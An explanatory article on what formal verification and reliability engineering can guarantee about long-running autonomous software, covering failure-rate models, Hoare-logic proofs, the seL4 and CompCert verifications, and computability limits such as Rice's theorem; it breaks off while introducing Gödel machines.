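# What formal verification and software engineering theory can guarantee about the long-run reliability of autonomous software

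## Correctness, reliability and lifetime

Formal verification proves mathematically that a program does what a precise written specification requires. Software reliability engineering estimates how often a program will fail from records of how it behaves in tests and in service. Regulators of aircraft, railways and nuclear plants have long had to judge what each kind of evidence is worth, because a failing program in those industries can kill people. Autonomous software, which chooses and carries out actions over time without a person approving each one, raises the same problem in many more places. The people who start it expect it to still be working properly, unattended, a month or ten years later.

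Whether anything could justify that expectation depends on a few distinctions that everyday talk about "reliable software" blurs.

### Faults and failures

A fault is a defect in a program, whether or not it has caused harm yet. For example, a program that averages the sensor readings of the last second might divide their sum by their number without checking that there were any readings. This fault is present from the start. If the sensor cable later works loose and a second passes with no readings, the program divides by zero and stops. The stop is a failure, an event in which the running system departs from required behaviour.

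Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues, in *Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing*, place a third term, error, between fault and failure. An error is the part of the system's state that may lead to a later failure, and a fault is dormant until it causes an error. Rushby (1994), in *Critical System Properties*, describes the sequence in terms of a system's internal states s₁, s₂ and so on. The system's outward behaviour stays correct until it enters state sₙ. Blaming sₙ would be a mistake, because the damage may have occurred in a much earlier state and passed unnoticed through every state in between. In a program that keeps a memory for months, the damage can occur months before the failure.

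A program is correct if it agrees with its specification on every permitted input, where the specification states precisely what the program must and must not do. A program is either correct or incorrect, regardless of how long it runs. The averaging program is incorrect if its specification permits a second with no readings. If the specification guarantees at least one reading every second, the same code is correct, but it will still stop when the cable comes loose. Avižienis and colleagues count that as a failure too, because their definition includes both service that breaks the specification and service that follows a specification that described the system's function badly. A correct program can therefore fail, although it is more common for an incorrect program to run for years without failing.

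### Why software fails at seemingly random times

Programs do not wear out as bearings and capacitors do. Butler and Finelli grant in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* that "software reliability" is meaningless in that sense, because a program is either correct or incorrect from the beginning. The phrase becomes meaningful when the program's environment is taken into account, because nobody can fully predict the inputs it will supply, and the program fails when one of them triggers a fault.

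Littlewood and Strigini (2000), in *Software Reliability and Dependability*, trace the uncertainty to two kinds of ignorance. Nobody knows exactly which inputs will come, and nobody knows where the faults are, because anyone who did would remove them. An engineer can count how often a given input arrives, but whether a program contains a fault is already settled, so a probability attached to it expresses an assessor's degree of belief.

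Littlewood (2000) argues in *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability* that probability applies to software failures, although some conclude otherwise because engineers often call these failures "systematic" to distinguish them from random hardware breakdowns. The term means only that the same circumstances, exactly reproduced, will produce the same failure again. When those circumstances will next occur is still uncertain. They are also hard to reproduce exactly, because they include the program's stored state, the timing, and sometimes what other programs on the same computer are doing. This is why programmers so often fail to reproduce a failure that a user has just reported.

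Reliability is the probability of running without failure for a stated time in a stated environment. Engineers usually describe the environment with an operational profile, the distribution of inputs that the software receives in use. The same averaging program may run for decades at a site with good cables and stop every week at a site with bad ones. The University of Washington lecture notes *Operational profiles* require a distribution that represents the inputs over the software's whole lifetime, which is hard to know at release if the software is meant to run for ten years.

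Faults also differ enormously in how often they cause failures. Littlewood reprints figures that E. N. Adams published in 1984 from problem reports on large IBM systems. In each of nine products, roughly a third of the faults were so rare that each would cause a failure about once in 5,000 years of running. About one per cent or less were of the most frequent kind, each causing a failure about every 19 months. A program with a hundred of the rarest faults is incorrect, but it would fail only about once in fifty years.

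### Failure rates and the survival function

Suppose a program receives K inputs an hour and fails on each one with the same small probability p, independently of the others. Its chance of getting through n inputs without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. In t hours it receives Kt inputs, and when p is small, (1 − p) raised to the power Kt is almost exactly exp(−Kpt). With λ standing for the product Kp, this gives the survival function

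R(t) = exp(−λt),

the probability that the program runs for t hours without failing. The number λ is the failure rate, the expected number of failures per hour. Butler and Finelli derive the formula along these lines and show how small p has to be in practice. For a control program that handles ten inputs a second and may fail with probability at most 10⁻⁹ during a ten-hour mission, p comes to 2.78 × 10⁻¹⁵.

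Under this formula, the chance of running without failure falls exponentially with time. If the averaging program meets an empty second about once in 10,000 hours, λ is 10⁻⁴ per hour and the mean time to failure, 1/λ, is nearly fourteen months. The program then has a 42% chance of lasting one year, a 37% chance of lasting as long as its mean time to failure, and a chance below one in 6,000 of lasting ten years. For a 99% chance of ten years without failure, λ would have to be about 1.1 × 10⁻⁷ per hour. That is a fairly ordinary requirement for a long-running program, but it is close to the range below 10⁻⁷ per hour that Butler and Finelli call "ultrareliability".

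All of this assumes that λ is constant, which means that the same program faces the same operational profile throughout. A program that has run for ten years is then exactly as likely to fail in the next hour as one that started this morning. If p drifts, an assessor has to estimate it separately for each point in time, and Butler and Finelli note that this takes even more testing than the constant case.

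A rate per hour suits software that controls something continuously. Other software needs different measures, and *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993) lists the common ones. The table's examples come from that paper and from Littlewood.

| Measure | Where it fits | Example of a requirement |
|---|---|---|
| Failure rate | Continuous control of a dangerous process | Aircraft flight control: 10⁻⁹ per hour |
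| Probability of failure on demand | A safety system that acts only when called upon | Reactor protection at Sizewell B in Britain: 10⁻³ per demand |
| Probability of surviving a mission | Tasks with a natural length | One flight without failure |
| Availability | Services where the length of an outage matters | US air traffic control: 3 seconds of downtime a year |

The aircraft figure of 10⁻⁹ failures per hour is reasonable for a whole fleet, even though 10⁹ hours is about 114,000 years. Littlewood and Strigini give a calculation, which they credit to D. R. Miller, showing that at this rate a fleet of 1,000 aircraft has a probability of about 0.1 of at least one such failure over a 30-year lifetime. (The figure holds if each aircraft flies between nine and ten hours a day, so that the fleet accumulates a little over 10⁸ flying hours.) An aircraft carries many critical systems, so allowing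 each a one-in-ten chance of causing a catastrophe is not overly cautious. The aviation requirement, as they quote it, excluded software faults. They object that a limit derived from risk analysis has to cover every cause of failure, including design faults.

The same arithmetic holds for any program that runs in many copies. A hundred thousand copies running continuously accumulate 10⁸ hours of operation in about six weeks. They also share every fault, so an input that reaches all of them at once, such as a date the program mishandles, can make them all fail together.

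### What autonomy adds

An autopilot and an AI agent that books travel or edits a database are both autonomous software by the definition above. The simple model fits AI agents less well in several respects.

How reliable an agent must be depends partly on how long it runs unattended. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) contrasts a coding assistant, whose user checks each suggestion before it takes effect, with an unattended workflow, whose output is the final action. An agent that succeeds on 90% of its tasks and fails unpredictably on the rest may be useful in the first role and unacceptable in the second. Longer unattended runs also make failure more likely. If errors are independent, an agent that gets each step right with probability 0.99 completes a hundred steps without an error only 37% of the time.

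Pan, Hong and Xie (2026), in *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems*, count unauthorised actions, privacy breaches and unsafe use of tools as failures, even when the final answer is right. They count a system as succeeding when it detects that its reasoning lacks support and refers the matter to a person. They also point out that a count of incidents can't be converted into a failure rate without a record of exposure, measured in hours, miles or tool calls. Published accounts of misbehaving agents seldom include this record.

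The operational profile is hard to specify for software in an open environment. A flight computer reads a fixed set of sensors, while an agent on the internet reads pages by strangers, some of them written to mislead it. The agent also changes its environment as it works, which affects its later inputs. An input distribution measured for one agent therefore may not hold for another doing the same job.

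Learned components, whose behaviour comes from training on data, often have no precise specification to meet and no single line of code that can be identified as the fault. Researchers mostly measure how often such systems succeed. Rabanser and colleagues argue that a success rate leaves out information an operator needs. Their measure of outcome consistency takes the success rate p̂ on each task over repeated runs, computes (2p̂ − 1)², and averages the results over the tasks. Of two agents with 50% accuracy, one that solves every task half the time scores 0, while one that always solves the same half of the tasks and never solves the rest scores 1. The second agent's operator can learn which tasks not to give it.

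The researchers ran 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between early 2024 and mid-2026, five times on each task of two benchmarks. Their overall score combines consistency, robustness to disturbances and how well an agent's stated confidence predicts success. It rose only a little, while accuracy rose considerably. Outcomes differed between runs even when the models' deliberate randomness was switched off, where that was possible. The researchers attributed such variation to factors such as arithmetic rounding and server load. A user of such a system therefore cannot achieve Littlewood's "exactly reproduced". However, two benchmarks are limited evidence, and the score does not measure reliability over time, so it cannot provide λ or a ten-year survival probability.

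Finally, some autonomous software changes itself. Avižienis and colleagues use "maintenance" for every modification of a system during its use, and they distinguish it from fault tolerance by its need for an outside agent. A program that rewrites its own code, or stores what it has learned as new parameters, carries out maintenance without an outside agent.

### Three questions

"Long-run reliability" can stand for any of three questions, and evidence that settles one of them may leave the others open.

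Correctness concerns whether a program is right as it stands now, and proof addresses this question. If the specification is sound and the hardware does not fail, a program with no faults has reliability R(t) = 1 for every t. With a constant failure rate λ above zero, however small, reliability is exp(−λt), which approaches zero as t increases.

Reliability over a lifetime means that a program runs for years without failure. Going by the IBM figures, a program known to be incorrect may still be reliable in this sense. However, confirming a very low failure rate by testing alone takes impractically long.

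A correct program can fail after it or its surroundings change. If a technician replaces the sensor with a model that reports every two seconds, the unchanged averaging program stops almost at once, because its specification assumed a reading every second. Pan and colleagues give a more realistic example, in which a maintenance assistant retrieves an outdated procedure, its language model presents the procedure as current, and a technician follows it, although no component has individually failed. They argue that evidence of reliability is valid only while the conditions behind it remain materially unchanged, and that a new model, tool or prompt requires new tests of whatever it affects.

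Each update that a system makes to itself and keeps can be treated as a repair that produces a new version. Littlewood had already explained that a bad fix can make a program worse by any amount, so the cautious course is to treat the repaired program as new and count only the failure-free running since the last fix. A program that rewrites itself every night would therefore never have more than a day of failure-free running to count.

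## Proving a program correct with a machine-checked proof

The program that averages one second of sensor readings is short enough to prove correct in a few lines, and proofs about much larger programs use the same pieces. Suppose n readings arrive during the second and the computer stores them as a[0], a[1] and so on up to a[n−1]. The program adds them into a variable s, keeps count in a variable i, and then divides to get the mean, m:

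```
s := 0
i := 0
while i < n:
    s := s + a[i]
    i := i + 1
m := s / n
```

C. A. R. Hoare published the usual notation for such proofs in 1969. A Hoare triple, {P} C {Q}, means that if condition P holds when program C starts, and C finishes, then condition Q holds at the end. P is the precondition and Q the postcondition. Here the precondition is n ≥ 1, and the postcondition is that m equals the mean of the n readings. (Assume for now that the computer's numbers can grow without limit.)

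The loop is the hard part, because n may be any number and nobody can write out a separate argument for each. The proof needs an invariant, a condition that holds at the start and that every turn of the loop preserves. A suitable one is

0 ≤ i ≤ n and s = a[0] + … + a[i−1],

which means that s is the total of the readings counted so far. The argument then goes as follows.

1. The invariant holds when the loop starts, because i and s are both 0 and the sum of no readings is 0.
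2. Each turn preserves it. Suppose it holds and i < n, so that the loop goes round again. Adding a[i] makes s the total of the readings up to and including a[i]. Raising i by one brings the count back into line with the total, and i is still at most n.
3. When the loop stops, i < n is false. Since i is also at most n, it equals n, and s is the total of all the readings. Dividing by n gives the mean, and the division is legitimate because n is at least 1.
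4. The loop does stop. The quantity n − i is a whole number that starts at n and falls by one on every turn, so there are exactly n turns.

The proof needs the precondition n ≥ 1 only at the division. Without it, the proof can't be completed, because nothing rules out n = 0. This unhandled case caused the loose-cable failure, and attempting the proof exposes it even if nobody has thought about loose cables. A person still has to decide whether to add a check to the program or a guarantee to the specification.

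### Runs of any length

The proof works by induction. The argument that a turn preserves the invariant does not depend on how many turns came before, so it applies equally to the first turn and the billionth. An agent with a small chance of error at each step becomes less likely to succeed as the run gets longer, but a proved invariant does not become less likely to hold, because it has no chance of error at each step.

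Software meant to run for years usually consists of an endless outer loop that reads the sensors, computes and acts. Such a program never reaches a postcondition, so the guarantee has to come from the invariant of the outer loop. Looking for an invariant forces the programmer to consider states that testing would take too long to reach. Suppose the program counts the milliseconds since it started in a 32-bit variable, whose maximum is 4,294,967,295. Each tick preserves the condition "the counter equals the time since the start" until the counter is full, and the next tick, after 49.7 days, resets it to zero. A month of testing would miss this error, but an attempted proof would fail immediately, because it must show that a tick preserves the condition from every state that satisfies it, including the state with a full counter.

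The assumptions of the proof have to hold for as long as the program runs. Proving the averaging program correct doesn't change its code, so a loose cable stops it just as often as before. A proved program's reliability over t hours is at least the probability that every assumption holds for those t hours, and estimating that probability requires evidence about cables, chips and people.

### Safety, liveness and model checking

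In 1977 Leslie Lamport separated safety properties from liveness properties. A safety property requires that something bad, such as a division by zero, never happens. If a program violates it, a record of the run up to the moment of violation is enough to show this. A liveness property requires that something good eventually happens, such as a reply to every request. No finite record of a run can refute it, because the reply might still come.

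Invariants prove safety properties, but proving liveness takes something like the shrinking quantity n − i, which shows that the program keeps getting closer to the good event. Unattended software needs both kinds of property, since a program that does nothing satisfies every rule about what it must never do. A liveness property sets no deadline, because it only requires the event to happen eventually. A requirement to reply within 100 milliseconds is a safety property, because the program has broken it as soon as 100 milliseconds pass without a reply.

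Model checking can establish both sorts of property without a person supplying an invariant. A model checker checks every state that a finite model of the program can reach, and if it finds a violation, it prints the steps that lead there. But ten 32-bit variables have about 2 × 10⁹⁶ combinations of values, and even good tools, which treat many states at once, often run out of time or memory. *Verification and seL4* (Heiser, 2019) lists this state-space explosion among the limits of automatic methods. These methods may scale to large bodies of code, but they generally prove specific properties and cannot prove the code correct as a whole.

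Deductive proof, the method used on the averaging loop, covers all values of n with one argument. But somebody usually has to supply the invariant, since no automatic method can decide for every program whether it is correct. In a machine-checked proof, a person supplies the ideas and a program called a proof assistant checks every step against the rules of logic.

### Refinement and the seL4 kernel

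An operating system's kernel runs in the processor's most privileged mode, so a fault in it can undermine every other program on the machine. A microkernel keeps this privileged part as small as possible and leaves drivers, file systems and networking to ordinary programs. In *seL4*, Klein, Elphinstone and colleagues (2009) presented a machine-checked proof of functional correctness for the microkernel of that name, which has 8,700 lines of C and 600 lines of assembly. To their knowledge, it was the first such proof for a complete general-purpose kernel.

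Because a single postcondition for a whole kernel would be unreadable, the team wrote the specification as a simpler, abstract machine. They then proved that every behavior of the C code is also a possible behavior of the abstract machine, a relation called refinement. For example, the abstract specification lets the scheduler, which decides which program runs next, pick any program that is ready to run or leave the processor idle. A more detailed executable specification has the scheduler search a set of queues in order of priority. The C code does the same search with pointers and arrays.

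To prove refinement, the team chose a relation R that states when a state of the detailed machine matches a state of the abstract one. They showed that from any matching pair, whatever step the detailed machine takes, the abstract machine has a step that leads to a matching pair again. R is in effect an invariant of two machines running side by side, so the match lasts through runs of any length. Write M_A for the machine with the abstract specification, M_E for the one with the executable specification and M_C for the one with the C program. The theorems are that M_E refines M_A and that M_C refines M_E, and together they give the main result:

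M_C refines M_A.

The model lets user programs make any change to the memory they can access, so the theorem needs no operational profile and covers careless and malicious programs as well as well-behaved ones. If the assumptions hold, the kernel never crashes, never dereferences a null pointer and always returns from a call. Always returning from a call is a liveness property of the kernel, and it does not extend to the programs running on it. An abstract scheduler that always left the processor idle would still meet the abstract specification, so a user who needs to know that an application will run has to check the more detailed layer.

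Most of the work went into invariants. The team proved more than 150, ranging from simple statements (no object sits at memory address 0) to long chains of conditions that make it safe to delete an object. Some fail briefly in the middle of an operation, as when the kernel has inserted a new item into a linked list but updated only one of the two links. The proof has to show that the operation restores these invariants.

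The kernel took about 2.2 person-years to design and write. The proof took about 20, including 9 spent on reusable tools and libraries. It ran to 200,000 lines, about 23 for each line of C. Klein and colleagues expected a second kernel to need only 6 person-years of proof. Heiser (2026), in *seL4*, says the proof base is now well over a million lines, for a kernel of 10,000 to 12,000 lines. He also reports that the effort grows with the square of the specification's size, so a specification ten times as long would take about a hundred times the work unless its designers could divide it into largely independent parts.

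Student projects and a port to another processor had exposed 16 defects in the C code before the main verification work began, and verification exposed another 144. None of the 144 involved a flawed algorithm, because the earlier proof about the executable specification had already removed those. Many were typing mistakes or misreadings of the specification. For example, the interrupt controller returned 0xFF to signal that there was no interrupt, but one line of code tested for zero. Though trivial, many such errors could crash the kernel or open a security hole.

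The 2009 proof stopped at the C code, and the kernel's reported speed came from an optimised message path that had not yet been verified. *Comprehensive Formal Verification of an OS Microkernel*, by Klein, Andronick and colleagues, later extended the proof to that path and added proofs about the compiled binary, access control and information flow. What has been proved still depends on the processor. The table combines the lists in the seL4 Foundation's *Verified Configurations* and Trustworthy Systems' *The seL4 verification project* with the confidentiality proof for 64-bit Arm, announced in 2026 in the seL4 Foundation's *seL4 security proofs now complete on AArch64*. Integrity here means that a program cannot change data without authority, and confidentiality means that it cannot learn information without authority.

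| Processor family | C code meets specification | Integrity and confidentiality | Binary matches C code |
|---|---|---|---|
| 32-bit Arm (ARMv7) | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| 64-bit RISC-V | Yes, with the fast path still in progress | Yes | Yes |
| 64-bit Arm | Yes | Yes | No |
| 64-bit x86 | Yes, without the fast path | No | No |

Each entry holds only for particular kernel settings, and some 32-bit Arm settings have only the first proof. A version for systems that mix critical and less critical tasks can limit how much processor time each task takes. Its functional-correctness proof is complete on RISC-V and in progress on 64-bit Arm, according to the seL4 Foundation's *seL4 Version 16.0.0 Release* (2026). The completed proofs cover only a kernel running on a single processor core, and the multicore proof is unfinished.

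A proof's trusted base is everything it relies on without proving. The seL4 Foundation's *What the Proofs Assume* lists what this includes for seL4: about 340 lines of assembly code on Arm, about 1,200 lines of code that start the kernel, the handling of the processor's caches, and the hardware itself. The proofs also assume that devices that write directly to memory do not overwrite the kernel. Where no proof covers the binary, the compiler must be trusted too. The confidentiality proof leaves out timing, so a program might still learn a secret from how long an operation takes. Sison (2026) describes work to include timing in the proofs, provided the hardware has suitable mechanisms.

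### A compiler that preserves meaning

A compiler translates the source code that programmers write into instructions for a processor, and a fault in it can turn a correct program into an incorrect one. CompCert is a C compiler with a proof that this does not happen. Leroy, in *Formal verification of a realistic compiler*, defines the behaviour of a program as everything an outside observer could see: its inputs and outputs in order, and whether it ends, runs for ever or "goes wrong". A program goes wrong if it performs an undefined operation, such as reading beyond the end of an array. Let S ⇓ B mean that program S has behaviour B, and Comp(S) = OK(C) that the compiler accepts S and produces C. The theorem is that, for every S and C and every behaviour B other than going wrong,

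if Comp(S) = OK(C) and S ⇓ B, then C ⇓ B.

The theorem covers programs that run forever, so invariants proved for a control loop's source code still hold after CompCert compiles it. It does not cover programs with undefined behavior. If the averaging program gets no readings in some second, it divides by zero, and the compiled version may then do anything. The theorem would also hold for a compiler that rejected every program. Leroy treats whether a compiler can compile useful programs as a matter of quality, which ordinary testing can establish.

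CompCert compiles a program in 14 passes through eight intermediate languages, and each pass has its own proof. Much as in the seL4 proof, a relation links states of the program before and after the pass, and each step of the original corresponds to one or more steps of the translation that preserve the relation and have the same inputs and outputs. One pass assigns a program's many temporary values to the processor's few registers. Two values may share a register only if the program never needs both at once, so the relation for this pass compares only the values that the program will still use. The procedure for finding a good assignment is complicated and hard to prove correct, and Leroy left it unproved. Instead, a small checker with a correctness proof examines each assignment, which is easier than finding one, and the compiler stops if the check fails.

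The version of CompCert that Leroy describes took about three person-years and 42,000 lines in the proof assistant Coq. The compiler's own algorithms make up 14% of those lines, the definitions of the languages 10% and the proof the remaining 76%. In a small set of benchmarks, the programs it compiled ran 12% slower on average than the same programs compiled by the standard compiler GCC at its second optimisation level. CompCert now handles almost all of the 2011 C standard on four processor families.

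Leroy names four things that a user still has to trust: the formal definitions of C and of the processor's instructions; the unverified parts at each end of the compilation chain, which at the time were the parser, the assembler and the linker; the software that turned the Coq development into a running compiler; and Coq itself.

### Errors in the proof

In 1993 Littlewood and Strigini objected that proofs can be wrong, through a mistake either by a person or by the software that produces the proof. This is hard to allow for, because an assessor who discovers that a proof is wrong still knows nothing about the program's failure rate, which might be very high or very low.

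They expected better techniques to reduce the problem greatly, and the design of proof assistants has achieved much of that reduction. In Coq, elaborate tools help the user construct a proof, and a small separate component then rechecks all of it. An error in the tools goes undetected only if the small component has a fault that lets it pass. Isabelle, the proof assistant used for seL4, can also export its proofs for an independent checker. Leroy thought the proof assistant was probably the least worrying of his four items. The step from C code to binary in seL4 is a little weaker, because it also uses two automatic solvers, Z3 and SONOLAR, which the seL4 Foundation rates below the proof assistants.

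Random testing can check a verified compiler independently of its proof. In *Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers*, Yang, Chen and colleagues (2011) describe Csmith, which generates random C programs that each have only one correct result. They compiled each program with several compilers and compared the outputs when it ran. Any disagreement exposed a fault in at least one compiler. Over three years they reported more than 325 previously unknown faults, including 79 in GCC and 202 in LLVM, the two main open-source compilers. Every compiler they tested silently produced wrong code for some valid program. This included the verified compiler CompCert at first, but its errors came from parts the proof didn't cover. According to the findings quoted in the seL4 Foundation's *seL4 Proofs*, six processor-years of testing found no wrong code in CompCert's development version of early 2011,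 and CompCert had none of the faults found in the middle stages of every other compiler. A serious error in the proof would probably have appeared in those stages.

The record of seL4 supports the same conclusion. According to the seL4 Foundation, more than 15 years of tests and use have exposed no functional-correctness defect in the roughly 10,000 lines of verified code. Heiser cites a rule of thumb of one to three faults per thousand lines, which would mean 10 to 30 faults in ordinary code of that size. The foundation exists to promote seL4, but the code and proofs have been public since 2014, and anyone who found a defect could publish it.

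*An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems* (Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues, 2017) examined IronFleet, Chapar and Verdi, three formally verified research systems that keep data consistent across several computers. Code reading and testing revealed 16 faults, two in the verification tools and 14 elsewhere. A fault in a verification tool can make an unproved program look proved.

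### Errors in the model

Littlewood and Strigini considered it a more fundamental objection that a proof applies to a formal description of a program and its surroundings, which may not match the real thing. Software has no clear equivalent of stress, so its designers can't allow for an imperfect model the way a bridge designer can, by making the beams thicker than the calculation requires.

Most of the faults that Fonseca and colleagues found fit this description. Eleven of the 16 were in the shim, the unverified layer that connects the proved code to the network and the disk. The proofs assumed that this layer worked as its developers had described. Three more were in the specifications. The researchers found no faults in the proved protocols, but the faults around them could crash servers or return wrong results to users.

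A program can match a mistaken specification perfectly. Ghanem (2026), in *Builder, Defender, Breaker*, observes that errors in the specification pass every check of the program itself. Klein and colleagues accept that this applies to seL4, but they argue that a person is more likely to notice mistakes in its abstract specification, which is only a third as long as the C code and uses simpler concepts. Proving a further property, such as confidentiality, also tests the specification, because the proof fails if the specification permits a leak.

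Csmith exposed a different kind of gap in CompCert, whose formal definition of the PowerPC processor omitted the limit on the size of a number inside one instruction. For programs that needed a lot of temporary memory, the compiler therefore produced an instruction that the real processor does not have. The proof was still valid for the processor as defined. In this case the assembler, the next tool in the chain, rejected the instruction, so no wrong program resulted.

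seL4 had a more serious case. Version 16.0.0, released in July 2026, repaired a fault that could crash the whole system on certain 32-bit Arm configurations, including verified ones. A program with enough authority could put a page of memory into use, withdraw it, and then ask the kernel to tidy the processor's cache for that page. The kernel did not check whether the page was still in use, and the hardware reported an error from which the kernel could not recover. The theorem that the kernel never crashes remained true, because it assumes that cache operations work correctly. The fault was present in all previous versions.

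The same release repaired a flaw in the code that switches between programs, which could let one program overwrite another's register. The proof also assumes that this code is correct. For version 17.0.0, developers audited the parts of the verified configurations that the proofs do not cover. The seL4 Foundation's *seL4 News* thanks the AI company Anthropic for reporting a number of the issues fixed in that version. According to the seL4 Foundation, defects have now been found in every class of unverified code in the kernel, so the list of assumptions has been a good guide for auditors. But an assumption such as "the assembly code is correct" covers many separate facts, and nobody had written down the one about pages no longer in use.

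In 1993 Littlewood and Strigini thought that proofs might eventually give "practically complete" assurance for small, well-understood problems, but that no such problems yet existed. The proved parts of seL4 and CompCert are reasonable candidates for the first ones. Both have precise requirements, and long efforts to find a counterexample to either have failed. The complete seL4 kernel is not a candidate, as the cache fault shows.

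Attackers are useful testers of verified software because they look for places where the machine differs from the model used in the proof. *The HACMS program* (Fisher, Launchbury and Richards, 2017) describes such tests in High-Assurance Cyber Military Systems, a programme that the US defence research agency DARPA began in 2012. At first, professional attackers could take over a small quadcopter in flight. After researchers rebuilt its software with verified components, the attackers had six weeks and the full source code but found no way in. In a later test on Boeing's Little Bird, a helicopter that can fly without a pilot, the attackers started with control of a Linux system running on top of seL4. They could crash Linux but could not get out of it to interfere with the flight.

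DARPA repeated the exercise in public with a drone at the DEF CON hackers' conference in August 2021, and Heiser reports that nobody compromised it. Neither test is enough to estimate a failure rate, because a few weeks of unsuccessful attacks cover very little of what attackers might try over years of service, and the cache fault had gone unnoticed for far longer than a few weeks.

Much of the software on these vehicles had no proof of correctness. The verified kernel limited the damage that one part could do to the others, which is valuable in a machine that has to keep flying with a compromised camera. The kernel's proof did not cover whether the flight program chose a sensible route. In a keynote abstract in the seL4 Foundation's *seL4 Summit 2026 Abstracts* (2026), Anjana Rajan makes the general point that every component may behave exactly as its proof requires while the system as a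 whole remains unpredictable.

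## What logic and computability rule out

No tool can correctly report, for every program and every safety rule, whether the program will ever break the rule. Such a tool would have made the years of work behind seL4 and CompCert unnecessary. The theorems support a much narrower conclusion than the claim, made by some writers on AI safety, that nobody can prove autonomous software safe.

### No checker works for every program

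Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no program can decide, for every program and input, whether that program eventually halts on that input. Suppose such a program, H, existed. Someone could then write a program D that reads the text of any program and uses H to find out whether that program halts when given its own text. D loops forever if H outputs yes and halts if H outputs no. When D is given its own text, it halts exactly when H's output is that it doesn't, so H is wrong about D.

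In 1951 Henry Gordon Rice extended this result to program behaviour in general. He proved that no algorithm can decide, for all programs, whether a program has a given behavioural property, if some programs have that property and others lack it. A behavioural property is one that depends on what a program does rather than how its text is written. This result is known as Rice's theorem.

For safety, the argument needs only a two-line program. Let P be any program, and consider this one:

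```
run P in a simulation
perform the forbidden act
```

The simulation prevents P from performing the act itself, so the new program breaks the rule only if it reaches its second line, which happens exactly when P halts. A checker that could correctly decide whether every program of this form is safe would therefore solve the halting problem.

*Superintelligence cannot be contained* (2016) uses this construction with harm to humans as the forbidden act, and concludes that containing a superintelligent machine is incomputable. That is true of a containment method that must let every harmless program run and stop every harmful one. The theorem does not apply to a method that may block harmless programs, because such a method can block every program it cannot verify as harmless.

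Many practical checkers reject some safe programs, some miss unsafe ones, and others occasionally run forever without giving an answer. The theorem implies that every checker has at least one of these weaknesses, but it doesn't prevent anyone from proving a particular program safe, as the proof about the averaging loop shows.

However, some safe programs can't be proved safe in a given proof system. Suppose the system proves only true statements. If every safe program had a proof of safety in it, one computer could run a program and watch for the forbidden act while a second went through all possible proofs in order of length. One of the two would always succeed, so together they could determine whether any given program is safe, which Rice's theorem rules out. So at least one safe program has no proof of safety in the system.

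For any consistent proof system that includes ordinary arithmetic, it is possible to write a program that is safe but that the system can't prove safe. The program goes through all the proofs in the system and performs a forbidden act if it ever finds a proof that 0 = 1, so it is safe exactly when the system is consistent. Kurt Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, of 1931, implies that such a system can't prove its own consistency, so it can't prove this program safe either.

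Engineers who want a proof can write the program so that a proof is feasible, as the designers of seL4 did. Rice's theorem matters more when software runs code that wasn't written with verification in mind, such as a script that an AI agent has downloaded or just written. George Necula's proof-carrying code, published in 1997, addresses this by requiring the supplier of the code to attach a proof. The recipient only has to check the proof, which is decidable, and can refuse code that arrives without one.

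### Real machines are finite

A common objection is that Turing's argument needs unlimited memory, which no real computer has. A machine with n bits of memory has only 2ⁿ states. If it runs without input, it must either halt within 2ⁿ steps or return to an earlier state and repeat the same cycle forever, so running it for 2ⁿ steps shows whether it halts. If it receives input, a checker can follow every possible input from every state the machine reaches, because the number of states is still finite.

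Questions about the behavior of a program with finite memory are decidable in principle, because it has finitely many states, but this helps very little in practice. One kilobyte of memory has 2⁸¹⁹² possible states, or about 10²⁴⁶⁶. A computer that had examined a trillion states every second since the Big Bang would have covered fewer than 10³⁰. Model checkers do far better on many programs, but every known method takes exponential time in the worst case. Verifying neural networks of realistic size runs into the same computational limits, even where the question is decidable.

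A proof also doesn't need the machine to be finite. In the proof about the averaging loop, numbers could be of unlimited size, so the program had infinitely many possible states, yet the proof took four short steps. Whether a proof is feasible depends much more on whether somebody can find a simple invariant than on the number of states.

### The argument from Kolmogorov complexity

Hasan (2026), in *Incompleteness of AI Safety Verification via Kolmogorov Complexity*, claims that verification has a limit that no amount of computing power could remove. The Kolmogorov complexity of a string x, written K(x), is the length of the shortest program that outputs x. A string of a million alternating zeros and ones has low complexity because a short program can print it, while the results of a million coin tosses almost certainly have a complexity close to a million bits because no much shorter program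 can reproduce them.

Each string x in Hasan's model records one interaction: an input, the system's output and the policy that the output must satisfy. Write Complies(x) for the statement that the output satisfies the policy. Hasan assumes that compliant strings are common, making up at least a fixed fraction of all strings at infinitely many lengths. Since few strings have short descriptions, some compliant strings must then be very complex. The theorem concerns any formal system T that proves only true statements, can express the statements involved and has proofs that a program can list. For every sufficiently large n, T proves no statement of the form

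Complies(x) and K(x) > n.

To see why, suppose T did prove such a statement for some large n. A short program could search T's proofs for the first one of this form and print the x in it. The program would need a fixed amount of text to describe T and the search, plus roughly log n bits to specify n. For large n that is far fewer than n bits, so x would have a description shorter than n bits. Since T proved that x has no such description, and T proves only true statements, this is a contradiction.

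The theorem does not support Hasan's inference that no fixed verifier can certify all compliant behaviours above any given complexity. It rules out proving Complies(x) and K(x) > n together, but K(x) > n is already unprovable on its own for large n, by a result that Gregory Chaitin published in 1974. A verifier only has to prove Complies(x), and the theorem gives no information about whether it can.

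The averaging program is a counterexample. Its input is a million random sensor readings, its output is a 32-bit number, and the policy requires the output to be the mean of the readings, suitably rounded. These interactions satisfy Hasan's assumption, and longer lists of readings make them arbitrarily complex. Yet we can prove that any compliant interaction complies by calculating the mean, rounding it, and comparing it with the output.

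The same holds for any policy that a computer can check by calculation, such as a minimum stopping distance in a given model of a car. But if a policy covers everything a program will ever do, some compliant programs cannot be proved compliant in T. This follows from the halting problem, without reference to complexity.

Hasan recommends attaching a proof of compliance to each output, which is sensible where the policy permits it. But if his corollary were true, this would fail for the same complex behaviours, because the attached proof would still have to be a proof in some formal system.

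### Software that has to trust its successor

A guarantee for software that rewrites itself must cover versions that do not exist yet. *Gödel Machines* (Schmidhuber, 2003) describes a theoretical program that rewrites its own code only after proving that the rewrite is useful. The program starts with axioms describing its hardware, environment, initial code and utility function, which is typically its expected total reward over the rest of its life. One part of the program deals with the environment while another searches for a new program and a proof that switching to it now gives higher utility than keeping the current code.

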